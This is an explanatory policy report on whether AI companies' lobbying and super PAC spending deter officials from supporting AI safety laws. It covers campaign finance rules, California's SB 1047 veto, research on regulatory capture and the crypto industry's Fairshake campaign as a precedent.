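# Industry political spending as a deterrent to officials backing AI safety rules

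## What counts as political spending, and which AI rules it concerns

Companies that develop artificial intelligence, and their investors, put money into American politics in two main ways. They pay lobbyists to argue with officials about bills, and since August 2025 some have also funded super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. By mid-July 2026, super PACs focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on that year's congressional races, according to a count by the research group OpenSecrets cited in the NPR report *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (WYSU, 2026). The largest of these groups says its mission is to oppose policies that stifle innovation and the people who support them. Critics see this as intimidation, because a legislator who watches a colleague come under attack may decide to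 leave AI alone. The spenders say they are advocating one national policy in place of many state ones. Judging whether the money has made officials less willing to back AI safety rules depends partly on knowing what the law lets each kind of spender do, and partly on knowing how officials would act if they were afraid.

### Lobbying

Federal law requires disclosure of lobbying but sets no cap on it. The Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) counts a paid employee or contractor as a lobbyist for a client after they make more than one "lobbying contact" and spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. A lobbying contact is any spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official on the client's behalf. Covered officials include members of Congress, their staff, the president and senior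 appointees. A company with its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. For an outside firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income from one client.

Registered lobbyists file a report every quarter. The report for January to March 2025 was due on 21 April, according to the Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements* (2025), so the public learns of a quarter's lobbying about three weeks after the quarter ends. Each report lists the client, the lobbyists' names, the general issues, the chambers and agencies they lobbied, and the income or expenses. Lobbyists also report certain political contributions twice a year.

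Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checks a sample of these filings annually. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) found that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in an estimated 94 percent of quarterly reports, but that about 22 percent of reports may have failed to properly disclose a lobbyist's earlier government job. The audit does not look for people who should have registered but didn't. The totals are therefore a fair guide to what companies spend on registered lobbying, but a poor guide to what it achieves, since filers don't have to report which member of Congress a lobbyist met or which side of a bill the client took.

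### Contributions and super PACs

Elections come under tighter rules. A corporation may not give to a federal candidate from its own funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024). It may instead set up a political action committee, or PAC, which collects money from its executives, shareholders and their families and passes it on to candidates. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits*, an individual may give a candidate $3,500 per election in 2025 and 2026, with the primary and general election counted separately, and may give a PAC $5,000 a year. An established PAC may give a candidate $5,000 per election. Matching a $10 million advertising campaign would take more than 2,800 individual donors, each giving a candidate the maximum in one primary.

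Such campaigns are possible because of two court rulings in 2010 on independent expenditures, which means money spent to support or oppose a named candidate without coordinating with any campaign. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, on 21 January, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on independent expenditures by corporations. According to the FEC's summary of the decision, the Court left the ban on corporate contributions in place and upheld disclosure requirements. On 26 March, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to a group that makes only independent expenditures. The cap of $5,000 a year per donor therefore could not apply to such a group. The court also upheld the duty to register and report (FEC, 2010). Groups of this kind, which the two rulings together made possible, are called super PACs.

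A super PAC may take unlimited money from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, but not from foreign nationals or federal contractors, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. An AI company that holds a federal contract therefore may not give, though its founders and investors may still give their own money. If a super PAC plans an advertisement with a candidate, the law treats the cost as a contribution and the ordinary limits apply. State law governs contributions in races for state office, and the limits vary, but the constitutional protection for independent spending applies in the states too.

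The courts treat corruption as an exchange. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court argued that spending is worth less to a candidate who had no part in planning it, and is therefore less likely to buy a promise. That argument fits spending in a candidate's favour but applies much less to attacks, because a super PAC does not need the cooperation of the person it wants to defeat, and the attack is no less effective without it. Spending meant to frighten other officials can be entirely legal.

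Super PACs must disclose their spending sooner than they must disclose their donors. Under the rules in the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee whose spending on an election reaches $10,000 must report it within 48 hours of the advertisement appearing. From 20 days before the vote until the final day, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Donors appear in the committee's regular monthly or quarterly reports, which must list anyone who gives more than $200 (52 U.S.C. § 30104). Officials can therefore follow spending against a colleague almost day by day, but the names of donors who gave in the closing weeks may not come out until after the election.

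### Nonprofits that need not name donors

Some political money passes through "social welfare" nonprofits, which are organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, they may lobby without limit in pursuit of their stated purpose, and may campaign for or against candidates if this is not their primary activity. Since 2020 they have not had to give donors' names to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), but they report the size of each large gift and keep the names on file.

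The limit on how much campaigning a nonprofit can do is unsettled. The IRS weighs the facts of each case. *Demanding Disclosure from Dark Money Nonprofits (Freedom Path v. IRS)*, by the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter disclosure, puts the practical ceiling at 49 percent of a nonprofit's spending. In autumn 2025 a federal court in Washington found the IRS standard unconstitutionally vague and asked for a new one. The government was still arguing against a bright-line test at a hearing on 12 May 2026, according to Law360's *Freedom Path, Inc v. Internal Revenue Service et al* (2026).

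A nonprofit that buys its own election advertisements must report the spending, within 48 hours once it reaches $10,000. It is less clear whether the nonprofit must name the donors who paid for them. The FEC adopted a rule in June 2022 affirming wider donor disclosure, but its commissioners were still debating how to apply it, according to *FEC Emergency Rule Affirms Greater Donor Disclosure Requirements for Nonprofits* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley. The nonprofit can also give to a super PAC, whose filings will then name the nonprofit but not its donors. However, another law firm, Skadden (2025), warns that using a nonprofit merely as a conduit to hide a donor can amount to illegally making a contribution in another's name. It cites a super PAC president who pleaded guilty to falsifying campaign finance reports after routing money this way.

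Donors sometimes prefer to be known. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its own $20 million gift to a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, although the nonprofit had no duty to disclose it (Urwin 2026, *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*). Secrecy protects donors from voters' anger, but donors who hope to influence officials by threat need those officials to know at least which group is threatening them and over what.

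### AI safety rules and preemption

In this report, AI safety rules are laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to assess, disclose or limit severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and systems that escape their developers' control. A typical law requires a developer to write a plan for testing its models for these dangers, publish the plan or a version of it, and report serious incidents to the authorities. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, for example, requires incident reports and public information about safeguards. Stricter proposals add outside audits or forbid the release of a model that fails its tests. The definition excludes laws on deepfakes, hiring software, children's chatbots or data centres, even where the same companies oppose them. A legislator's vote on one of those laws is weak evidence of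 how they would vote on a safety bill.

Congress has passed no general AI statute. Members of both parties say they want one, but in July 2026 WYSU described the effort as stalled. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, said there that the main dispute so far was whether to spend much time on federal AI legislation at all. In practice, a bill also needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, which means support from both parties. States face lower barriers because they can legislate on most subjects without waiting for the federal government, and in most states one party holds the governor's office and both chambers of the legislature. A fairly small number of state legislators are therefore worth a great deal of attention, since a developer will not readily give up customers in California or New York and a safety law in either state can affect the whole industry.

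Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The Constitution makes valid federal statutes supreme, and Congress can preempt state law expressly by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find preemption where a company could not obey both laws or where a state law obstructs a federal purpose. The effect on state AI safety rules depends on what Congress puts in their place. Congress could replace them all with a single national standard. Under floor preemption, a federal minimum would displace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for a fixed number of years.

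Industry groups argue that developers cannot sensibly build one product to satisfy fifty legislatures, and one of their early advertisements against a New York candidate warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules." Their opponents object less to a national standard than to losing state laws before Congress has agreed on a replacement. Anthropic attached that condition to its gift, saying the nonprofit opposed federal efforts to freeze state progress "without adequate federal safeguards." Preemption appeals to companies that dislike state safety laws because one vote in Congress could undo years of losses in the states. Members of Congress are therefore targets for the same money as state legislators, even if they have never written an AI bill.

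### Why primaries attract the money

In a safe seat, one party is almost certain to win in November, so its primary in effect chooses the officeholder. Far fewer people vote in primaries than in general elections, so the same budget allows more spending per voter. If a group spends $2 million in a district where 80,000 people vote in the primary and 320,000 in November, that is $25 per primary voter or $6.25 per general-election voter. Advertising may also do more per dollar in a primary, because voters cannot use party labels to choose between the candidates and many of the names are unfamiliar. Even an incumbent in a safe seat may therefore fear a well-funded primary challenger.

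AI and technology groups on both sides spent more than $29 million on the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, a safe seat in Manhattan, according to WYSU. Heavy spending in such a race can backfire by making its target famous. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, called the industry's election spending "a real experiment." The general argument for focusing on primaries is also tentative, but it is a reason to look there first.

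### Four effects of money on officials

Deterrence occurs when officials change their conduct because they expect that becoming a target would hurt them, whether or not anyone ever spends the money. They must also believe that the group would carry out its threat. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, told NPR that whichever side won would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates." If she is right, most of the evidence should come from officials the groups never attacked. Legislators would withdraw as sponsors, accept amendments that weaken the bill or miss votes after the threat became known. The change would be largest among those facing a difficult primary and smallest among those about to retire. Some legislators would admit in private that they still liked the bill.

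Much of this would be hard to see, since a bill that a frightened legislator never introduces leaves no record. Other pressures, such as a governor's veto threat, party leaders or a large local employer, can also make a legislator back down, so timing alone is weak evidence that political spending was the cause.

Money can also change who wins, without any official changing position. In that case, legislative votes would shift only in seats that changed hands, and the winners there would disagree with the losers about AI. A group's record of victories is weak evidence of this effect, because groups can choose to back favourites who would have won anyway. Comparing those races with similar ones where the group didn't spend would give better evidence. Spending can also deter officials without changing a seat's position on AI. A super PAC might defeat a supporter of safety rules and frighten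 legislators elsewhere, even if another supporter takes the seat.

Spending that buys access works by getting legislators' attention. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that seeks to reduce the influence of money in politics, said that such spending "helps shape who is at the table" when legislators write new laws. Evidence of this would include meetings that donors got and others did not, and passages in a bill that match a company's draft. Access can influence a bill without making legislators afraid. A committed sponsor of a safety bill might let a company's lawyers rewrite the bill's definitions simply because they were in the room.

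Companies usually say that their political spending persuades officials, and persuasion certainly happens. Lobbyists often know more about a technology than the officials they meet, and a bill can have real defects. An official who was persuaded on the merits should keep the new position after the threat of political spending has gone, and colleagues who don't face another election should move in the same direction after hearing the same evidence. An official who was deterred should drift back once the super PAC closes or retirement is near. Stated reasons don't help much in telling the two apart, because a legislator who backs away out of fear will usually cite the same worries about innovation as one who believes them.

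## Lobbying on AI bills, 2023 to 2026

Federal lobbying on AI was flat until 2023 and then grew quickly. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted the organisations whose federal lobbying filings mentioned artificial intelligence, data centres or autonomous vehicles. There were just over 300 in 2022 and more than 1,000 in 2025. The number of individual lobbyists rose from 1,332 to 3,570, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups did 82 percent of the hiring, and many of them have little to do with developing AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists on the subject, 91, and Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association each had 28 or more.

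### Federal totals

The leading AI developers were late to start lobbying the federal government. OpenAI hired its first federal lobbyists in November 2023 and spent about $250,000 by the end of that year. Anthropic started in March 2024. The chip designer Nvidia, which had resumed lobbying in December 2022, spent about $600,000 by the end of 2023. Meta was already among the largest corporate lobbyists in the country.

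| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about $24 million | $26.3 million | $13.1 million |
| Nvidia | $0.6 million | $5.0 million | $2.6 million |
| Anthropic | about $0.7 million | $3.1 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | about $1.8 million | $3.0 million | $2.2 million |

Most of the 2025 totals come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Anthropic's total comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026). The approximate 2024 figures are calculated from the growth rates in these two sources. The 2026 column combines first-quarter figures relayed by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) with second-quarter figures from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More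 Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, employed 42 lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, by Tanglis and O'Grady's count. That was almost as many as Google had and more than Nvidia had. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Andreessen Horowitz among the ten technology companies that lobby most, and reports that the firm joined Meta and OpenAI in opposing state AI laws.

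Lobbying spending has grown unevenly. Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic cut theirs in the last quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic raised theirs again in the first half of 2026, but Nvidia's fell further, from $1.4 million in that quarter to $1.25 million in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's spending has levelled off. It spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). That brings its total for the first nine months of the year to about $19 million, slightly less than in the same months of 2025.

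OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are together still increasing their spending on lobbying. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put their combined third-quarter spending at about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the previous quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. That growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while Issue One's figures add up to $4.4 million, so the watchdog evidently uses a broader count than Issue One. Its $7.5 million is therefore not comparable with the figures in the table.

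### What the filings omit

A quarterly lobbying report gives one sum for everything a client lobbied on. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's lobbyists worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy infrastructure as well as AI transparency, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the $6 million went to each. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, but any such estimate depends on how analysts divide fees that filers report only as totals.

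Lobbying on "AI" also covers much more than AI safety rules. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity, military procurement and health care as well as safety standards. In June the Commerce Department's export controls on the company took its models offline, and negotiations followed. Some of the recent growth in lobbying therefore comes from a company defending itself against the executive branch, with no bill involved. Minkin (2025) found that eight large technology companies spent a combined $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, while Congress was considering the moratorium on state AI laws. However, those companies had many other interests in Washington at the time.

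Keyword searches of lobbying filings miss some AI lobbying and overstate how much some lobbyists do. A lobbyist who mentions AI once in a year counts the same as one who works on nothing else. The searches also miss data centre lobbyists who write only "energy infrastructure" on the form. Chief executives may be missing from the filings too, since they can meet a president or senator several times without spending enough of their time lobbying to count as lobbyists. Nvidia's Jensen Huang met President Trump repeatedly in 2025, and in 2026 he and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg joined a White House advisory council on AI.

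These totals exclude spending by lobbyists in state capitals such as Sacramento and Albany, who register under state law. This is the most serious omission for AI safety rules, because the first large fight over an AI safety bill took place in California.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and versions of them that another developer had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning, or training further. Developers would have had to write and publish a safety protocol, take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing catastrophic harm, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Catastrophic harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks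 causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers would also have needed a way to shut down the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would have protected whistleblowers and placed some duties on companies that rent out computing power.

Supporters considered the required safeguards modest. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz said most of them amounted to having a policy, telling the state what it is, and following it. Opponents thought the legal risk would discourage developers from releasing powerful models, especially open ones that anyone can download and modify.

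Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz and the California Chamber of Commerce campaigned against it. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it, which gave the governor political cover within his own party. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as supporters.

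Lobbying clearly changed the text. In July, Anthropic wrote to Wiener offering support if he amended the bill, and in August he announced amendments that he presented as a response to industry. They made five main changes:

- The attorney general lost the power to seek civil penalties before any harm had occurred, except where there was an imminent threat to public safety.
- A proposed new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, disappeared. A nine-member board inside an existing agency took over part of its role.
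- Developers who made false statements to the state would no longer face criminal penalties for perjury.
- Developers would have to show "reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, a more familiar and less demanding legal standard.
- The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning spared small companies that adapt someone else's model.

Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still objected, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Legislators passed it in late August, by roughly three to one in each chamber. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

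Newsom (2024) explained in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that he vetoed the bill because of its design. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and said that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act. He announced on the same day that leading experts would help the state develop safeguards.

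The Office of Senator Wiener replied, fairly, that the message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The governor could have asked for a wider bill if he was worried about dangerous small models, or a narrower one if he was worried about burdens on harmless uses, but the two complaints together don't point to any particular amendment. They are equally consistent with a governor who sincerely preferred to regulate uses instead of models and with one who had decided to veto the bill and was looking for reasons.

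Newsom had evidently absorbed the opponents' case by the time he vetoed the bill. His veto message opens with the fact that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and it ends with a warning against needlessly thwarting innovation. CalChamber (2024) used much the same language about innovation and the state's position as a global hub when it thanked him for the veto. Earlier in September, at a conference run by the software company Salesforce, he had expressed concern about a chilling effect on open-source developers.

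But a governor has reasons to protect a large local industry even without lobbying, since its employees and investors pay a good deal of California's income tax. Newsom did not object to AI regulation in general. He had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the previous 30 days, and a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter safety bill by the same senator. Lobbying probably contributed to the veto by supplying arguments and making the cost to the industry hard to ignore, but the public evidence doesn't show how much it mattered compared with Newsom's own interest in the state's economy. The August amendments are much stronger evidence of influence because the bill's sponsor named industry as the reason for them.

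### How lobbying works on an official

Companies lobby first to gain access to officials. They "want to have friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives," Issue One's Michael Beckel told Fortune (2026). Officials have limited time, so even a company with a good argument benefits from being heard early and often. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together paid for 324 lobbyists, about three for every five members of Congress.

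The best evidence that money helps secure a meeting comes from a field experiment unrelated to AI. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a liberal advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The group told a randomly chosen set of offices that the visitors were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Of the offices told that the visitors were donors, 12.5 percent offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4 percent of the others. Donors got meetings with senior policymakers in general three to four times as often.

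Because the group assigned the wording at random, the difference cannot be due to donors being better informed or more persistent. Most offices refused both kinds of request, however, so the result rests on a small number of meetings. The experiment did not measure whether anyone changed a vote. It tested campaign donations by individuals, whereas a company that hires a lobbyist is paying the lobbyist and not the official, though many lobbyists and executives also donate.

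Lobbyists who gain access to legislative offices can help draft bills. Legislative staff are few and often cover a dozen subjects, and a company's lawyers can offer them finished text. Anthropic did this openly in its letter on SB 1047. Companies can also do it out of public view. Issue One alleges that in 2026 Meta tried to insert a grant of legal immunity into a Senate bill on children's safety.

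Technical information matters more in AI than in most fields, because developers know things about their models that nobody else does. Some scholars fear that companies can overwhelm regulators with it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 2,664 written comments submitted in 40 federal consultations on AI. Businesses cited fewer sources than most other commenters. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited more law and government material than individual companies, which suggests that companies describe their own experience and their associations make the legal case.

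This is evidence against one theory of how industry influences policy, but only for public comments, which anyone can read and answer. Private briefings have no such check. A company can also convey a lot of information about its own systems without citing anything. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether the comments changed any rule. They cite earlier work by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

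Finally, lobbyists warn officials about jobs and investment. OpenAI's warning about engineers leaving California is typical. Such a warning can be honest, since regulation does sometimes lead to job losses, and an official who responds to it may be representing their constituents. But officials can't easily test the warning in advance, and the company knows far more than they do about whether it would move.

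### Research on regulatory capture

Critics often describe the combined result as regulatory capture. In early 2024, before the fight over SB 1047 had got far, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts about whether capture was happening in the United States. Their paper, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, neither heavy lobbying nor bad policy is enough on its own to count as capture.

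They conducted 17 interviews, mostly with American researchers, think-tank staff and current or former congressional aides, and approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss at all, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, industry's influence over academic research in 10, and its management of the information that reaches officials in 9. Most interviewees worried about weak or absent rules, whereas an older theory holds that large companies seek strict regulation to keep out smaller rivals. Yet most did not think American AI policy had already been captured. With so few interviews, the counts are a guide to what informed people had noticed in 2024 and don't measure how much each channel matters.

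Later studies have relied more on documents. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a study that searched news coverage of major global AI events for 27 known patterns of corporate capture and found methods similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News reports are a reasonable source for identifying these methods, but they are a poor guide to how often the methods succeed because journalists have more reason to write about influence than about its absence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 for assumptions about AI that senators and witnesses shared, including ones that originated with industry. Officials influenced in this way would be sincerely convinced and would not feel that they had given in to pressure.

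AI companies also don't all lobby for the same policies. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." His description fits much of the industry, but Anthropic spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in the first half of 2026, and it had cautiously backed the amended SB 1047 when OpenAI opposed it. A total for "AI lobbying" therefore combines spending by companies that have taken opposing positions on regulation.

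### A request without a penalty

Lobbying can change officials' positions considerably without frightening them. A lobbyist can ask for a vote and explain why a clause won't work, but refusing usually doesn't hurt an official at the next election. The strongest threat a lobbyist can make is that a company will move its jobs elsewhere, and in 2024 most California legislators either didn't believe that threat or decided to accept the risk. Wiener kept his seat and introduced another bill. Wei and colleagues excluded private threats against policymakers from their analysis because they considered such threats less relevant in the United States, a reasonable judgement about AI policy in early 2024.

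Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes lobbying as a continuation of election spending after the winners take office. A legislator who knows that a company's backers also fund a super PAC may think about the next primary when the company's lobbyist makes an ordinary request about an amendment, even if the lobbyist never mentions the election.

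## The crypto campaign of 2024 and the logic of a spending threat

The cryptocurrency industry's political spending has given legislators a recent reason to think about the next election when a company lobbies them. The industry's super PAC network, Fairshake, spent about $133 million on the 2024 elections, and in July 2025 President Trump signed a law the industry wanted. Many people in Washington concluded that Fairshake had frightened Congress. Some evidence supports this, but most of the defeats and votes attributed to Fairshake also have good alternative explanations. A former Fairshake adviser now helps lead the largest AI super PAC network, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*.

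### Fairshake's money and targets

The network consists of three super PACs. In 2023 and 2024, Fairshake itself spent $40.7 million on independent expenditures, Defend American Jobs, which backs Republicans, spent $57.8 million, and Protect Progress, which backs Democrats, spent $34.5 million, according to the FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2025). Together they would have ranked fifth among all super PACs. Most of the money came from companies, mainly the exchange Coinbase and the payments firm Ripple. By August 2024 crypto corporations had put more than $119 million into federal elections, nearly half of all corporate money contributed that year, according to Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (2024).

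By early June 2024 Fairshake had spent only about $11.3 million, nearly all of it against Katie Porter, a Democratic House member running for an open Senate seat in California, according to Fortune's *Coinbase donates $25 million to super PAC Fairshake* (2024). It spent $10 million against her in the three weeks before the primary on 5 March. CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024) reported that Fairshake said she had taken campaign cash from banks, drug companies and oil companies, and that her campaign replied that billionaires were trying to rig the primary with misinformation. One advertisement based its claim on three donations of $500, $2,000 and $2,900 from company executives, according to Molly White. Google removed another for breaking its advertising policies, according to *California Senate election*, a page in Follow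 the Crypto's database of the industry's political spending.

It is not clear what Porter had done to provoke this. BNN Bloomberg's *Crypto's Political Money Cannon Still Has Millions to Deploy* (2024) says she had voted against bills the industry supported. Mueller's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (2025) says she favoured strict financial regulation but had taken no real position on crypto.

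Sherrod Brown of Ohio was a more obvious target. He chaired the Senate Banking Committee, had complained in a hearing about fraud and theft in crypto markets, and in 2024 voted against loosening the banking rules on crypto. Defend American Jobs spent $40.1 million to help his Republican challenger, Bernie Moreno, a blockchain entrepreneur. It spent almost all of that between 13 August and 12 September, at more than $1.1 million a day, according to Sludge's *The Crypto Industry Could Decide the Fate of the Senate* (2024). Moreno won. The network classed this money as support for Moreno, so a count of only spending "against" candidates omits the largest attack of the campaign.

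Protect Progress spent about $10 million each on two Democrats running for the Senate, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, and both won. Backing both parties annoyed some donors. When the venture capitalist Ron Conway learned that the network would support Moreno, he told Coinbase's chief executive and others that Democrats had to win Brown's seat, and said he would stop giving. But backing both parties meant the industry could offer or withhold support whichever party won.

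Fairshake says it supports candidates who will help to pass good crypto legislation and opposes those who won't. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group that Coinbase launched, grades politicians on crypto. A Fairshake spokesperson presented the Ohio result as the voters' judgement on Brown, whose agenda the spokesperson called "deeply out of touch with Ohio values", according to Salem News' *Crypto taking on Brown again* (2025).

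In Ohio, however, none of the network's advertisements for Moreno mentioned crypto, as The Washington Times (2024) noted. They praised his family and his views on energy. The advertisements against Porter and against two House Democrats, Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush, didn't mention it either, and the names of the three super PACs give no hint of the industry behind them, as The New Republic's *The Crypto Bros Are Taking Over Politics* pointed out. One innocent reason is that few people choose a senator for their views on crypto, and any campaign uses the arguments that work. But leaving crypto out also meant that voters saw an ordinary attack on a politician's integrity, while politicians could see who was paying and why.

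### The case that Fairshake frightened Congress

The GENIUS Act followed, setting rules for stablecoins, which are digital tokens that hold a fixed value against the dollar. Republicans had 53 seats in the Senate, so they needed Democratic help to reach 60 votes. They got it in June 2025, when the bill passed 68 to 30 with votes from Slotkin and Gallego.

Some direct evidence suggests that fear of the industry's money played a part. Before a procedural vote in May, Stand With Crypto announced that it would count the result on its scorecard, which The Nation (2025) called a far from subtle signal that campaign money would depend on the vote. Common Dreams relayed an argument, first reported by The Lever, that Democrats needed to win the next election and so could not risk alienating "a very vocal and wealthy group of donors." One crypto advocate told Mueller that the industry had wanted to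 build a mystique: "You should never dare cross them, because it's the end of you."

Fairshake also made sure politicians knew how much it had left. In July 2025, before its official filing was due, it told Politico it had more than $140 million in reserve. NOTUS's *The Cryptocurrency Industry Wants CLARITY When Congress Returns* described this as a message to potential opponents. That December, a second and larger crypto bill was under negotiation. In *Democrats in crypto talks are working against the campaign-season clock*, Mueller (2025) expected the network to start spending heavily against members who stood in the way if the talks did not move soon.

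In May 2024, ten weeks after Porter's defeat and six months before Brown's, the Senate voted to overturn an accounting rule for banks that hold customers' crypto. The vote offers a rough test of whether Porter's defeat frightened senators, because if it did, the vulnerable ones should have moved most. Eleven members of the Democratic caucus voted yes, according to Diehl's *Every Democrat Who Enabled Trump's Crypto Corruption*. They included three of the five Democratic incumbents who faced competitive races that autumn (Bob Casey, Jacky Rosen and Jon Tester) and eight of the other 46 members of the caucus. However, senators from closely divided states also tend to be more moderate and friendlier to business, so the same pattern could have appeared without Fairshake. Brown, who had as much to fear as any of them, voted no.

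### Other explanations for the defeats

Porter would very probably have lost anyway. In California, the top two primary candidates advance to the November election regardless of party. Porter came third with about 15 percent of the vote, some 16 points behind the Republican Steve Garvey. Adam Schiff, the Democrat who came first, had run advertisements that raised Garvey's profile among Republicans, because Garvey would be easier to beat in November than Porter. A three-week advertising campaign is unlikely to account for a 16-point gap.

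Ohio is a better case for the industry. Brown lost by less than four points, so the industry's $40 million could have made the difference. But Trump carried the state by about 11 points. Brown ran well ahead of his party, and he could easily have lost even if the industry had spent nothing. Tim Scott, the Republican who now chairs the Banking Committee, said the industry "put Bernie Moreno in the Senate", but he was speaking at a crypto conference and had reason to flatter his hosts.

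In House races, Fairshake joined attacks that others had begun. The super PAC of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobby, started spending against Bowman in mid-May 2024 and spent $9.9 million. Fairshake started a month later and spent $2.1 million. Against Bush, AIPAC's super PAC spent $5.2 million from late May and Fairshake spent $1.4 million from late July. Two people with direct knowledge of Fairshake's deliberations told Mueller that it took its cues from AIPAC, and one of them said it did so largely "to get the headline". A Fairshake spokesperson rejected this entirely.

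Mueller found that AIPAC, its staff or its super PAC had also spent money in 61 of the 65 races that Fairshake entered. Much of that overlap could be chance. AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates, and if each was in a different race, they covered about three quarters of the seats at stake, so AIPAC would have been involved in around 50 of 65 races by chance alone. The timing of the spending against Bowman and Bush is better evidence than the number of shared races. AIPAC's spending can't explain the result in Ohio, where it spent nothing against Brown.

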